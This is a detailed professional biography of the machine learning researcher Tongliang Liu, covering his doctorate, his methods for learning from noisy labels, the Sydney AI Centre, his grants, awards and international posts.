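# Tongliang Liu: a professional biography

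## Education and the doctorate with Dacheng Tao

Tongliang Liu is a machine learning researcher, an associate professor in the University of Sydney's School of Computer Science and the director of the Sydney AI Centre. Liu works on trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make learned models reliable when data are wrong, shifted or deliberately manipulated. Since the doctorate, Liu has focused on noisy labels, where some training examples are recorded with the wrong answer, such as a photograph of a wolf labelled "dog", and on generalisation, which is how well a model performs on examples it was not trained on.

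Online profiles disagree about Liu's rank, mostly because some are old. The University of Sydney's *Dr Tongliang Liu* lists "lecturer", while *Tongliang Liu* at MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university where Liu holds an affiliated post, lists "senior lecturer". In Australia, lecturer is the first regular teaching and research post, roughly equivalent to a US assistant professorship. Senior lecturer is the next rank up, and associate professor is one step below full professor. Liu gives the current rank on a personal page with news up to March 2024, and ACSW's *Dr. Tongliang Liu*, on the site of the Australasian computing association CORE, lists the same one. The newest dated profile, *Tongliang Liu* from the Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA), was updated in November 2025. It confirms the directorship but gives no rank.

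### Hefei, Sydney and Barcelona

Liu studied electronics engineering and information science in Hefei, at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), and received a bachelor's degree in 2012. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) gives that date in its author note and describes Liu as "currently pursuing" a computer science PhD at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). BIMSA and MBZUAI list the same two universities. The Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that awards competitive grants for university research outside medicine, paid for part of the doctoral work, and Liu and Tao acknowledged two of its grants.

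Liu's supervisor, Dacheng Tao, is also a USTC graduate. Tao has a master's from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a PhD from London, according to the heading of Tao's after-dinner speech *Toast to the University* (2018). By the middle of Liu's doctorate, Tao was a prominent professor at UTS, working on computer vision, data mining and machine learning. Academia Europaea's *Dacheng Tao* credits Tao with more than 400 publications and a place on Thomson Reuters' highly cited lists for 2014 and 2015. Tao took a chair at the University of Sydney in 2016, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation's *Tao, Dacheng*, and Liu moved there too.

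Before that, Liu spent six months in Spain. DeepAI's profile *Tongliang Liu* lists Liu as a visiting PhD student at the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics and the economics department of Pompeu Fabra University from October 2015 to March 2016. DeepAI is an aggregator, so its profile is weak evidence by itself, but a 2017 paper by Liu supports it. The paper's co-authors include the statistician Gábor Lugosi, who held posts at both institutions, and Gergely Neu, who worked at Pompeu Fabra.

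UTS holds the thesis, *The complexity of algorithmic hypothesis class* (2016). *Dacheng Tao*, an entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctoral supervision, lists Liu as Tao's student, with a UTS doctorate from the same year. The list of students doesn't include thesis titles, but the subject matter links the two records. The thesis abstract covers error bounds for multi-task learning and for stable algorithms, and Liu published a paper on each in 2017, both with Tao.

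### Rules an algorithm will never choose

A learning algorithm picks a prediction rule from a hypothesis class, the set of all rules available to it. The rule's error on the training examples can be measured, but its error on new examples is unknown. Theorists therefore prove generalisation bounds, which guarantee that, with high probability, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by no more than a stated amount. The classical method makes this guarantee hold for every rule in the class at once, so the stated amount grows with the richness of the class. One standard measure of richness is Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best rule in the class can match labels assigned by coin flips. If a class can match any sequence of coin flips, it can also memorise its training data, so a low training error is no evidence that the chosen rule will predict well on new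 examples.

The thesis starts from the observation that an algorithm may never output some of the rules in its class, so a bound doesn't need to cover them. Liu therefore studied the *algorithmic hypothesis class*, the subset of rules that the algorithm will output or is likely to output, and looked for ways to measure the subset's complexity. Bounds based on this smaller set should be tighter.

*The complexity of algorithmic hypothesis class* works this out for two families of methods. The first is k-dimensional coding schemes, which summarise unlabelled data with a small set of reference vectors. The second is multi-task learning, where one system learns several related tasks together, and the thesis proves that the tasks constrain one another, which shrinks the set of reachable rules. It then offers two more general tools. One uses the geometry of the data and can give a very small complexity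 when the examples fall into a few tight, well-separated clusters, even where Rademacher complexity is very large. The other uses stability, and Liu took this part furthest.

An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes what it learns. Earlier definitions measured the change in the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, measured the change in the learned rule itself. They treated rules as points in a space with a distance, and called an algorithm *uniformly argument stable* if swapping any one of its n training examples moves the learned rule by at most α(n). This condition is stronger, because two different rules can have the same losses.

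The payoff is geometric. If no single example can move the rule far, then n examples drawn at random will mostly cancel out, and the learned rule will land near its average position. In the simplest setting (a Hilbert space, where distances behave as in ordinary geometry) the learned rule lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

r = α(n) × √(2n log(2/δ))

of that average. The ball of radius r is the algorithmic hypothesis class. For many common algorithms α(n) shrinks like 1/n. Taking α(n) to be exactly 1/n and δ to be 5%, the radius is about 0.027 with 10,000 examples and 0.0027 with a million. The class that matters gets smaller as data accumulate, while the class the designer wrote down stays the same size. Liu and colleagues showed that the ball's Rademacher complexity falls at the rate of α(n), so typically like 1/n.

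For the ordinary gap between error on new data and training error, the bound improves little on earlier results. It contains a second term, from the randomness of the sample, that shrinks only like 1/√n and dominates the first, and the paper describes the result as "essentially equivalent" to earlier ones. The main improvement is in a modified comparison, which multiplies the training error by a factor a/(a − 1), slightly above one, before subtracting it from the error on new data. The whole bound then falls like 1/n. However, with a = 11 the factor is 1.1, so a rule with 10% training error starts from 11%, and no amount of data removes the extra point. The theorem is therefore most useful when training error is close to zero. It also holds with high probability, whereas previous guarantees of this kind held only on average.

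Liu and colleagues applied the bounds to two common methods: empirical risk minimisation with a penalty on complicated rules, and stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each training example. The proofs require predictions that are linear in the input, so they cover neural networks only under an older training scheme that freezes every layer except one. The theory therefore falls well short of explaining modern deep learning. The paper also left open how to define the reachable class using the distribution of the data as well as the properties of the algorithm. In a later University of Sydney project, *statistical deep learning theory*, Liu's group applies the same idea to the question of why deep networks do so well on unseen data.

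### Learning from wrong labels

Label noise is first on Liu's list of research interests, although it does not appear in the thesis abstract. The paper behind that interest dates from the middle of the doctorate. Liu and Tao considered two-class problems in which a share of the labels has been flipped at random. They used two noise rates: ρ₊, the probability that a positive example is labelled negative, and ρ₋, the probability that a negative example is labelled positive. The rates may differ, but they must sum to less than one. Within each class, the chance of a flip must not depend on the input, which rules out cases such as an annotator who mislabels only blurry photographs.

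Researchers already had methods for this setting, but most were built around a particular loss function. A 2013 method by Natarajan and colleagues was more general, but it could turn a convex training problem, which has no misleading local solutions, into one that is not convex. Liu and Tao borrowed a technique from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another. The noisy data are one distribution and the clean data a second, and importance reweighting corrects for the difference by counting some examples more heavily than others. The weight on an example is

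weight = (probability that its label is the true one, given the input) ÷ (probability of that label being recorded, given the input).

Suppose that 20% of positives and 10% of negatives are flipped, and take an input that is truly positive with probability 0.8. Its label in the data is positive if it was a true positive that kept its label (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or a true negative that was flipped (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so the probability of a positive label is 0.66. If the label is positive, the example gets weight 0.8/0.66, or about 1.21. If it is negative, the weight is 0.2/0.34, or about 0.59, because flipping has raised the probability of a negative label from 0.2 to 0.34. Since 0.66 × 1.21 is about 0.8 and 0.34 × 0.59 is about 0.2, the weighted noisy data have the same effect on training, on average, as clean data.

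The formula seems to require the true probabilities, which nobody has. But the noise acts on them in a simple way:

P(recorded positive) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × P(truly positive) + ρ₋.

In the example, that is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.66. Anyone who knows the two rates can estimate the recorded-label probability from the noisy data and solve the equation for the true-label probability. Because the weights are never negative, a convex loss stays convex. Liu and Tao proved that, if the estimates are accurate, any loss function designed for clean data will work this way without slowing the learned classifier's approach to the best one.

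Earlier work had mostly assumed the noise rates were known or found them by trial and error, but they can be estimated from the same equation. The probability of a recorded positive is never below ρ₋, and it equals ρ₋ exactly when the input is certainly negative. The minimum of the estimated probabilities across the data set therefore gives an estimate of ρ₋. In the example, the clearest negatives would still carry positive labels 10% of the time, so ρ₋ is 10%. The minimum probability of a negative label gives ρ₊ in the same way.

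For this to work, the data must contain at least one input that is certainly positive and one that is certainly negative. Liu and Tao thought this "very likely to hold" in classification, since inputs far from the boundary between the classes are rarely ambiguous. The assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, but less so for tasks such as predicting which patients will relapse. If the clearest negative still had a 5% chance of being positive, the estimate of ρ₋ in the example would be 13.5% instead of 10%.

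To test the estimator, Liu and Tao flipped labels at known rates and tried to estimate those rates. On a diabetes data set with true rates of 0.1 and 0.3, their method averaged 0.096 and 0.304 over ten random splits. Cross-validation, which tries out candidate rates and keeps whichever performs best, gave 0.154 and 0.162. The new method was less accurate on a smaller heart-disease data set, where it returned 0.121 and 0.131 when both true rates were 0.2. A lack of clear-cut inputs can only push the estimates up, so these low figures must come from errors in the estimated label probabilities. The method takes the minimum of those probabilities, which tends to select the one that erred furthest downwards.

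The classification tests used six standard data sets and three pairs of noise rates, with up to 40% of the labels flipped in each class. The table shows average percentage accuracy for two types of model and two common loss functions.

| Model and loss | Noise ignored | Label-dependent costs (Natarajan and colleagues) | Reweighting, rates estimated | Reweighting, rates cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
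| Kernel, hinge | 75.04 | 75.44 | 76.29 | 76.48 |
| Kernel, logistic | 71.75 | 72.69 | 73.13 | 73.23 |
| Linear, hinge | 75.03 | 76.06 | 75.72 | 76.81 |
| Linear, logistic | 75.05 | 75.72 | 76.24 | 76.43 |

Reweighting has the best average in every row, but its margins over ignoring the noise are modest, at 1.4 to 1.8 points, and individual results often varied by several points between splits. Some of the gains under heavy noise were much larger. On a breast cancer set with 40% of the labels in each class flipped, reweighting raised the accuracy of the kernel model with hinge loss from 57.88% to 68.79%. On a German credit set under the same conditions, accuracy rose only from 62.32% to 63.04%.

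The last two columns somewhat weaken the case for the paper's second contribution, the new estimator. Rates found by cross-validation led to slightly better classifiers, even though the estimator's rates were much closer to the truth on the diabetes data. Cross-validation picks whatever rates improve accuracy, whether or not they are correct. Liu and Tao recommended the estimator for its speed, which seems a fair reason to use it. They also acknowledged that the results depend on estimating the recorded-label probabilities well. A simple logistic model did this so poorly that they left its results out.

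Others have since extended the method to more than two classes. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) combines it with a deep network and a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true label is recorded as each possible label. The clear-cut inputs that the estimator needs are now called anchor points, and Liu co-wrote papers in 2019 and 2021 on how to do without them.

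## The Sydney lab and the Sydney AI Centre

Tao moved from UTS to the University of Sydney in December 2016, and Liu followed as a lecturer, probably in 2017. According to the University of Sydney's *Highly cited researcher joins School of Information Technology* (2016), Tao planned to bring AI into other departments' work, find mathematical guarantees for deep learning, and build prototypes of intelligent systems. The work on guarantees was close to the subject of Liu's thesis. Liu's profiles don't give a start date for the Sydney job. The best evidence for 2017 is an ARC project on labels that arrive in a stream, which ran from 2018 to 2020. Liu was an investigator on it with Tao and another Sydney researcher, Chang Xu, and academics usually apply for such grants the year before the project starts.

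Liu's promotions are also undated, but author notes and profiles narrow down the dates. Liu was still a lecturer in March 2022, according to *Trustable Co-label Learning from Multiple Noisy Annotators* (2022). The MBZUAI profile that lists "senior lecturer" mentions a fellowship Liu won in September 2022, so it must have been written after that. The author note in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023), evidently revised after the preprint first appeared, gives "associate professor" and lists a 2024 award. If these notes were up to date, Liu rose two ranks in about two years.

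### A centre with a robot maker's name

The university launched the UBTECH Sydney Artificial Intelligence Centre in June 2017, with Tao as its first director. UBTECH Robotics is a Chinese company founded in 2012 that makes humanoid robots. The University of Sydney's *University partners with UBTECH to explore the future of AI* (2017) valued the centre at A$7.5 million. The centre's researchers were to give machines such as robots, self-driving cars and drones the ability to "perceive, learn, reason and behave", and to train PhD students in universities and industry. Tao hoped to see humanoid robots "walk out of our research centre and into ordinary people's households".

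It isn't clear how much of the A$7.5 million came from UBTECH. The student newspaper Honi Soit, which was wary of the company's commercial aims, reported that UBTECH had invested all of it. A university spokesperson told Yoo (2017, *A giant Chinese humanoid startup is opening an AI centre*) only that the partnership was worth that amount, which could include staff time or equipment. The vice-chancellor, Michael Spence, spoke of "philanthropic support" at the launch, which suggests that at least some of the money was a gift.

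A May 2018 funding announcement from UBTECH, the sponsor, listed Tao among the company's recent hires, as chief scientist for AI (RoboticsTomorrow, *UBTECH Robotics Announces Largest Artificial Intelligence Funding in History*, 2018).

### From Tao to Liu

The centre still had UBTECH's name and Tao as its director in December 2019, according to the University of Sydney's *Professor Dacheng Tao named ACM Fellow* (2019). Both had changed by July 2022, when MBZUAI's talk notice *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) introduced Liu as director of the "Sydney AI Centre".

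No public announcement of either change seems to exist, so their exact dates are guesswork. In March 2021 the Chinese online retailer JD.com reported, in *Photo Gallery* (2021), that Tao had become director of its new research arm, JD Explore Academy. Liu's author note from March 2022 mentions the lab but not the centre. If the note was current, Liu took over between March and July 2022. But author notes are often months old by the time a paper appears, so a handover at any point after Tao's move to JD.com would also fit the evidence. An expired sponsorship or a wish to attract other companies could explain the new name.

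Tao seems to have left Sydney in stages. A World Academy of Sciences biography, written while Tao was a senior vice-president at JD.com, also lists Tao as an adviser and chief scientist of the University of Sydney's Digital Sciences Initiative. The Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation gives no end date for Tao's Sydney chair. By 2025 Tao was a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to a speaker profile from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN.

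The fullest description of the centre under its new name is the University of Sydney's *Our researchers*, which is undated and probably several years old. It still includes Tao and lists Google Brain as a partner, although Google merged that group into DeepMind in 2023. It names 13 Sydney academics working on 11 projects, which range from decoy systems that lure hackers to logic-based explanations of AI decisions. None is about humanoid robots. Liu is listed on three projects, which cover streaming labels, label noise, and the use of causal structure to transfer knowledge between tasks.

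Only three of the 11 entries name a funder. Google Brain, Alibaba, Facebook and a university fellowship paid for work on making large and small models run efficiently, and ARC fellowships paid for one project by Liu and one by Xu. The centre looks more like a shared name for separately funded projects than an institute with a large budget of its own.

The centre's present size and funding are harder to establish. The University of Sydney's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a current overview of its research, lists Liu under all three of its themes but doesn't mention the centre. The centre is also missing from the engineering faculty's *Research centres and institutes*, but that list covers only centres with ARC funding, so the omission means little. BIMSA's profile from November 2025 still lists Liu as the centre's director.

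### The Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab

The lab Liu founded is a research group within the School of Computer Science. It existed by March 2022 and probably by 2020 or 2021, since an undated University of Sydney profile that lists him as its director includes a 2020 award and nothing later. The group studies noisy labels and noise in the inputs, which can come from faulty sensors or from an attacker, according to the University of Sydney's *Developing AI-based solutions that enhance industry performance*. Adversarial noise consists of small, deliberate changes that make a model err. The group also works on transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from one task in another, and on the causes behind patterns in data, learning without labels, and the theory of generalisation.

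Noisy labels get the most attention. Liu's list of selected publications, which runs to 2023, has 22 papers under that heading, eight on adversarial noise, seven on transfer learning and four on learning theory. The headings are loose, and one of the 22 papers is about learning without labels.

Xiaobo Xia, whose doctoral thesis Liu supervised, co-wrote seven of the 22 papers and was first or joint first author of five. Liu also reports that students have won Google PhD Fellowships, but doesn't name the winners.

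Several Chinese companies have funded the group. Liu, in *Grants Page*, lists three industrial grants as lead investigator:

- a joint AI programme with JD.com, from 2022 to 2025
- a ZhanDa project on processing outdoor images when the training labels are unreliable, from 2021 to 2023
- a 2021 project for the delivery company Meituan on analysing drone images with few or no labels

The ZhanDa and Meituan projects are close to the lab's main subject, since companies that collect images in bulk can rarely afford to label every one carefully. The JD.com programme began the year after Tao joined the company, which may have helped, though nothing on record shows that it did. Liu also mentions faculty awards from Meituan and the phone maker OPPO.

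Liu reports about A$4.5 million in total funding as lead investigator. That includes three ARC grants, money from the Japanese research institute RIKEN and a faculty grant for extending the thesis work to deep learning. Liu doesn't say how much came from the companies.

### Learning without anchor points

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (Xia, Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is an example of the group's work on noisy labels. It addresses a weakness in the reweighting method from Liu's doctorate, namely its reliance on anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is almost certain.

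With more than two classes, the noise rates form a transition matrix, T, whose entry in row i and column j, Tᵢⱼ, is the probability that an example of class i is recorded as class j. For any input, the matrix connects the true-label probabilities to the recorded-label probabilities:

P(recorded j) = T₁ⱼ × P(truly 1) + T₂ⱼ × P(truly 2) + … and so on for every class.

Suppose annotators record wolves as "wolf" 70% of the time, "dog" 20% and "fox" 10%. For a photograph that is certainly a wolf, every other term in the sum is zero, so the recorded-label probabilities are exactly 70%, 20% and 10%, which is the wolf row of the matrix. A model trained on the noisy data can estimate those probabilities, so one anchor point per class is enough to fill in the whole matrix.

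Now suppose the clearest wolf photograph has a 20% chance of showing a dog, and annotators label dogs "wolf" 10% of the time, "dog" 85% and "fox" 5%. The same procedure then returns 58%, 33% and 9% for the wolf row, which is wrong because it treats uncertainty about the animal as annotator error.

Even small errors in the matrix can change which class appears most probable. In a five-class example, Xia and colleagues changed two entries, altering the matrix by 2% in total. The most probable true class changed from the fourth, at 30%, to the third, at 28%, while the fourth fell to 26%. Cross-validation worked well for finding the matrix in Liu and Tao's two-class tests, but it becomes far too slow with more classes, because a matrix for 10 classes has 90 independent entries and one for 100 classes has 9,900.

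The 2019 method, *T-Revision*, starts with a rough matrix and improves it during training. It has two stages:

1. A neural network learns to predict the recorded labels, mistakes included. For each class, the method picks the example with the highest predicted probability of that label, treats it as an anchor point whether or not it is one, and reads off a first estimate of the matrix, T̂.
2. A network learns to predict the true labels. The method multiplies its predictions by T̂ + ΔT to get recorded-label probabilities, where ΔT is a table of corrections that starts at zero. It then weights each example by the ratio of the two probabilities, as in Liu and Tao's method, and adjusts the network and ΔT together to reduce the weighted error.

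Training stops when the model best predicts the recorded labels of a held-out set, so the procedure needs no clean labels. It also avoids inverting the matrix, a step that had hurt accuracy in earlier methods.

The second stage is based on the reasoning that, with the correct matrix, the weighted error on noisy data approaches the error on clean data as the sample grows, so a better matrix should allow a lower error. Xia and colleagues call this a heuristic. Their theorem bounds the gap between the weighted error in training and its expected value, but it doesn't show that the corrections lead to the true matrix. It also assumes that the corrected table is a valid transition matrix (with no negative entries, for example), which the experiments didn't enforce.

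Xia and colleagues tested the method on standard image collections, replacing 20% or 50% of the labels with wrong ones chosen evenly from the other classes. They ran each test on the full data and again after removing likely anchor points. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, they removed the clearest 20% of images in each class. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five runs. Co-teaching, a rival method, selects examples likely to have correct labels and doesn't use a transition matrix.

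| Images and share of labels flipped | Likely anchor points | Co-teaching | Reweighting | Reweighting with T-Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | kept | 82.38 | 86.77 | 89.63 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | removed | 81.72 | 85.53 | 88.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | kept | 72.80 | 80.16 | 83.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | removed | 70.44 | 77.70 | 81.55 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | kept | 54.23 | 58.35 | 65.40 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | removed | 53.21 | 56.60 | 62.00 |
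| CIFAR-100, 50% | kept | 41.37 | 43.97 | 50.24 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | removed | 40.06 | 39.28 | 44.75 |

T-Revision improved reweighting in every row, by about 3 to 7 points. The gains were tiny on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where accuracy was already around 98%. Revision also helped Forward, another method that relies on a transition matrix. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels flipped, the two revised methods were nearly tied.

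The evidence that missing anchor points were the problem is weaker. Removing the clearest images also leaves a smaller and harder training set, and Co-teaching, which does not use anchor points, lost accuracy too. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped, it lost 2.4 points and plain reweighting lost 2.5. Reweighting lost much more than Co-teaching only on CIFAR-100 with half the labels flipped, where it lost 4.7 points against 1.3. On CIFAR-100, revision also helped more when the likely anchor points had not been removed. Xia and colleagues suggest that the examples chosen as anchor points are unreliable even then, and that learning the matrix and the classifier together helps in any case. So T-Revision may be better understood as a general way to correct poor matrices than as a remedy for missing anchor points.

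The test on real mistakes used Clothing1M, a set of a million unreliably labelled photographs of clothes. Revision raised the accuracy of reweighting from 70.95% to 74.18%, while Forward with revision reached 72.25% and Co-teaching 58.68%. However, Xia and colleagues used 50,000 clean labels to set up the first matrix. The result therefore supports revising a matrix but doesn't show that the whole procedure works on noisy labels alone.

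Li, Liu, Han and colleagues (2021) later took up the missing guarantee in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points*, which sought a way to learn the matrix without anchor points, backed by a proof. They point out that noisy data don't determine the matrix without a further assumption. A network can absorb part of the noise into its "true" predictions and leave a milder matrix to account for the rest, and the result will match the recorded labels equally well.

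Like Liu and Tao's method, T-Revision assumes that the noise rates don't depend on the input. Liu's group has since worked on matrices that vary with the input. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* lets them vary with the annotator as well, because a careful person and a hasty one make different mistakes.

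## Fellowships, awards, MBZUAI and editorial work

### Two ARC fellowships

In November 2018 the Australian Research Council (ARC) approved a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) for Liu's work on noise that varies with the input. The DECRA is a three-year fellowship that contributes to salary and research costs. The ARC's grant record, *Feature-dependent label noise learning for big data analytics* (2021), gives a term of June 2019 to May 2022 and a value of A$425,700, including any goods and services tax. The tax is 10% in Australia, and A$425,700 is exactly A$387,000 plus 10%, so the fellowship itself was probably worth A$387,000. The average in that round was about A$385,000. The ARC funded 200 of the 1,162 applications it considered in the round, or 17.2%, according to its *Selection Report* on the following year's DECRAs.

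The features in the title are an input's measurable properties, such as the pixels of a photograph, so feature-dependent noise has rates that vary with the input. According to *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, a paper by another group, most earlier methods either assumed that the rates don't vary with the input or lacked theoretical guarantees.

Ignoring the dependence can produce the wrong answer. Suppose a fifth of wolf photographs are blurry, and annotators label 5% of the sharp ones and 55% of the blurry ones "dog", but never label a dog "wolf". The average error rate for wolves is then 15%. If a blurry photograph has a 0.9 probability of showing a wolf, the probability that its label is "wolf" is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. A method that applies the average rate everywhere divides this by 0.85 and gets 0.48, which makes the animal seem more likely to be a dog. Dividing by 0.45,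 the correct figure for blurry photographs, gives the original 0.9.

Finding that figure is the hard part. In Liu and Tao's original setting, one pair of noise rates applied to the whole data set, so every example could help to estimate it. With feature-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent noise, each photograph may have its own rates, and most data sets contain each photograph once, with a single label. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how the rates vary, for instance that similar inputs have similar rates. Liu lists six papers from 2020 to 2022 with this kind of noise in their titles, so the group worked on it a good deal during the fellowship or just after it.

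Liu's second fellowship was larger than the first and supported research on a different subject, adversarial noise. It was one of 100 Future Fellowships, four-year awards for mid-career researchers, that the Australian Research Council (ARC) announced on 13 September 2022 (*$94 million in Future Fellowships for research projects of national significance*, 2022). The approved sum was A$764,534, according to the ARC's *Minister's Approval for ARC Future Fellowships for Funding Commencing in 2022 Schedule* (2022) and the University of Sydney's *Seven researchers receive ARC Future Fellowship funding* (2022).

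CivicGraph's *Modelling Adversarial Noise for Trustworthy Data Analytics* (2026), a third-party listing, gives the amount as A$848,873, which is 11% above the approved sum. CivicGraph does not explain the difference, but later adjustments for inflation could account for it. The listing's end date of June 2027 implies that the fellowship began in mid-2023, which fits the dates of 2023 to 2027 on Liu's list of grants.

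A simple model shows why small changes to an input can do so much damage. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.001, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether the sum is above or below zero. Changing one pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the sum by only 0.00001. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that moves the sum the same way, for a total of 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.004. Deep networks are more complicated, but attackers can still calculate which way to change each pixel. A model that copes well with random errors from a faulty camera may therefore still fail against an attacker.

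The Australian Research Council describes the changes as imperceptible. The University of Sydney gives the example of "adversarial patches" that make a self-driving car misjudge the colour of a traffic light or mistake a stop sign for a high-speed sign. A patch is usually visible, so these are different kinds of attack, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

The project's title suggests the approach Liu had already used for labels, which is to estimate how the noise arises and then correct for it. The published summary lists theory and practical defences as aims but does not describe a method. Its prediction of "the next great step for artificial intelligence" is best read as grant-application language. Liu had a paper, *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Defense*, at a major conference in 2022, so the research was under way before the funding arrived.

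The Australian Research Council (ARC) received 627 applications for the 100 fellowships in its 2022 round, a success rate of 15.9%, according to its *Selection Report*. The engineering and computing panel had the lowest rate of the four panels, with 23 successes from 167 applications, or 13.8%. The University of Sydney won 7 fellowships from 62 applications. Half of each assessment depended on the candidate, including publications, supervision and leadership, and only a quarter on the quality of the project, so Liu's record counted for more than the proposal. Liu's yearly payments are too small for the second of the scheme's three salary levels, so the ARC appointed Liu at the first.

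Liu says that only three researchers in Australia won a Future Fellowship in information and computing sciences that year, which is probably right. The Australian Research Council (2022) listed the titles of all 100 projects for the Australian Senate, and three are clearly about computing: Liu's, one by Fuchun Guo at Wollongong on cryptography, and one by Yulei Sui at UTS on finding security flaws in software. A fourth, on detecting alertness from speech, is borderline. The list doesn't include field codes, so it can't confirm the count.

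### Awards from 2020 to 2024

Most of Liu's awards are for early-career researchers, so Liu was judged against people of similar experience rather than the whole field. In September 2020 the newspaper The Australian named Liu one of its 40 early achievers. According to MBZUAI, five of them were in engineering and computer sciences. Neither Liu nor MBZUAI explains how the newspaper chose them. In December 2021 the University of Sydney's engineering faculty gave Liu its award for early-career research excellence, which was presumably open only to the faculty's own staff.

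Liu's best-documented international award is "AI's 10 to Watch", which IEEE Intelligent Systems, a magazine of the engineering association IEEE, gives every two years. A committee of AI researchers chose the ten recipients from "dozens of nominees", according to the IEEE Computer Society's *2022 Recipients of AI's 10 to Watch Announced*. Liu calls it a 2023 award because the magazine published the 2022 list in its March/April 2023 issue. The magazine extended eligibility for that edition to ten years after the PhD, and Liu, who received his in 2016, was well within the limit.

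According to the citation, Liu's theories and algorithms for noisy labels have influenced machine learning, computer vision, language processing and data mining, because large data sets in all these fields contain many labelling errors. Two of the other winners, Hongzhi Yin at the University of Queensland and Liang Zheng at the Australian National University, also worked in Australia. Five of the ten citations mention trustworthy AI or something close to it, so Liu's speciality was popular by then.

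In July 2023 Liu became a finalist for the Eureka Prize for Emerging Leader in Science. The Australian Museum runs the Eureka Prizes across all of the sciences. The University of Sydney's *Announcing the 2023 Eureka Prize finalists* (2023) commends Liu's work on making AI more reliable and its decisions easier to justify. Stephanie Partridge, a dietitian at the same university, won the prize that August, according to the Australian Museum's *Australia's leading science awards announce 2023 winners* (2023).

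Liu also lists a 2024 award for outstanding research contribution from the computing association CORE. There is less support for this award, which is missing from Liu's profile on the site of CORE's conference, ACSW. The profile mentions the IEEE award and both ARC fellowships, so perhaps it predates the CORE award. Liu served on CORE's ranking committee for machine learning in 2023.

Liu's profiles list no prizes from 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since the newest profile, BIMSA's, doesn't list awards from any year. Liu won further competitive funding in October 2025, when the ARC backed a project by Liu and Yu Yao on vulnerabilities in large language models, according to a social media post reproduced by Lightnews (2025).

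### MBZUAI and other posts abroad

Liu became a visiting associate professor of machine learning at MBZUAI in September 2022. MBZUAI still used the visiting title in June 2023, but Liu's personal page now lists the position as affiliated associate professor. Liu kept the Sydney position throughout.

MBZUAI (2023) reported that 17 of its researchers had 20 papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Liu co-authored seven, more than anyone else at MBZUAI, and Kun Zhang came next with six. Liu's MBZUAI post probably didn't lead to most of his seven papers, because he had held it for only nine months and had been publishing with Zhang and a third MBZUAI researcher, Mingming Gong, since 2016.

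One of the seven papers, *Which is Better for Learning with Noisy Labels*, was by Yao (then a postdoctoral fellow at MBZUAI), Liu, Gong, Zhang and three others. It compares two ways of handling wrong labels. One models the noise, as Liu's methods do with a transition matrix. The other is based on semi-supervised learning, in which only some examples have labels. It typically keeps the labels that look reliable, discards the rest, and also learns from the inputs left unlabelled.

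How much the unlabelled inputs help depends on how the data came about. A person writing a digit first decides which digit to write and then draws it, so the class causes the image. The distribution of images is then a mixture with one part for each class:

P(image) = P(0) × P(image, given 0) + P(1) × P(image, given 1) + … and so on up to 9.

Images of the same digit tend to form a cluster, which an algorithm can find without labels. A few reliable labels are then enough to identify which digit each cluster represents. Sometimes the input causes the label instead, as when a loan officer reads an application and then approves or rejects it. The mix of applications generally contains no information about the officer's rule, so extra applications without decisions won't help anyone learn it.

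Yao and colleagues concluded that neither approach is always better. According to MBZUAI, the semi-supervised methods depend heavily on how the data arose, while methods that model the noise do not. The team recommended a hybrid of the two and proposed an estimator, CDNL, to detect the causal structure from the noisy data, since designers often won't know it. The finding is a reason for caution about the benchmark tables common in this field, because a method that performs best on one collection of images may do worse on data with a different origin, even if the share of wrong labels is the same.

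MBZUAI has also hosted meetings that Liu helped to organise. In *Professional Services*, Liu lists a joint workshop between MBZUAI and RIKEN in 2023 and a symposium in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 on trustworthy foundation models (large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks).

Liu's link with RIKEN is older and probably more important to his research on noisy labels. He became a visiting scientist at RIKEN's AI centre in Tokyo in April 2020. Masashi Sugiyama of RIKEN co-wrote 7 of the 22 papers on Liu's list of selected work on noisy labels. One of them is the 2019 paper on anchor points, so this collaboration also began before the appointment. RIKEN funded a project by Liu on trustworthy machine learning in 2022, and the two sides held a joint workshop in Sydney in July 2025.

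Liu also has two posts in China. USTC, where Liu studied as an undergraduate, made Liu a visiting professor in September 2022, the same month as the MBZUAI appointment. BIMSA, in Beijing, lists Liu as a fellow but gives no start date or description of the duties.

### Editing journals and running conferences

Liu also helps to decide which research gets published. At a journal, an action editor (elsewhere usually called an associate editor) handles individual papers, choosing reviewers, weighing their reports and deciding or recommending whether to accept. An editor-in-chief oversees the whole journal, including its standards, choice of editors and disputed cases, and a co-editor-in-chief shares that job.

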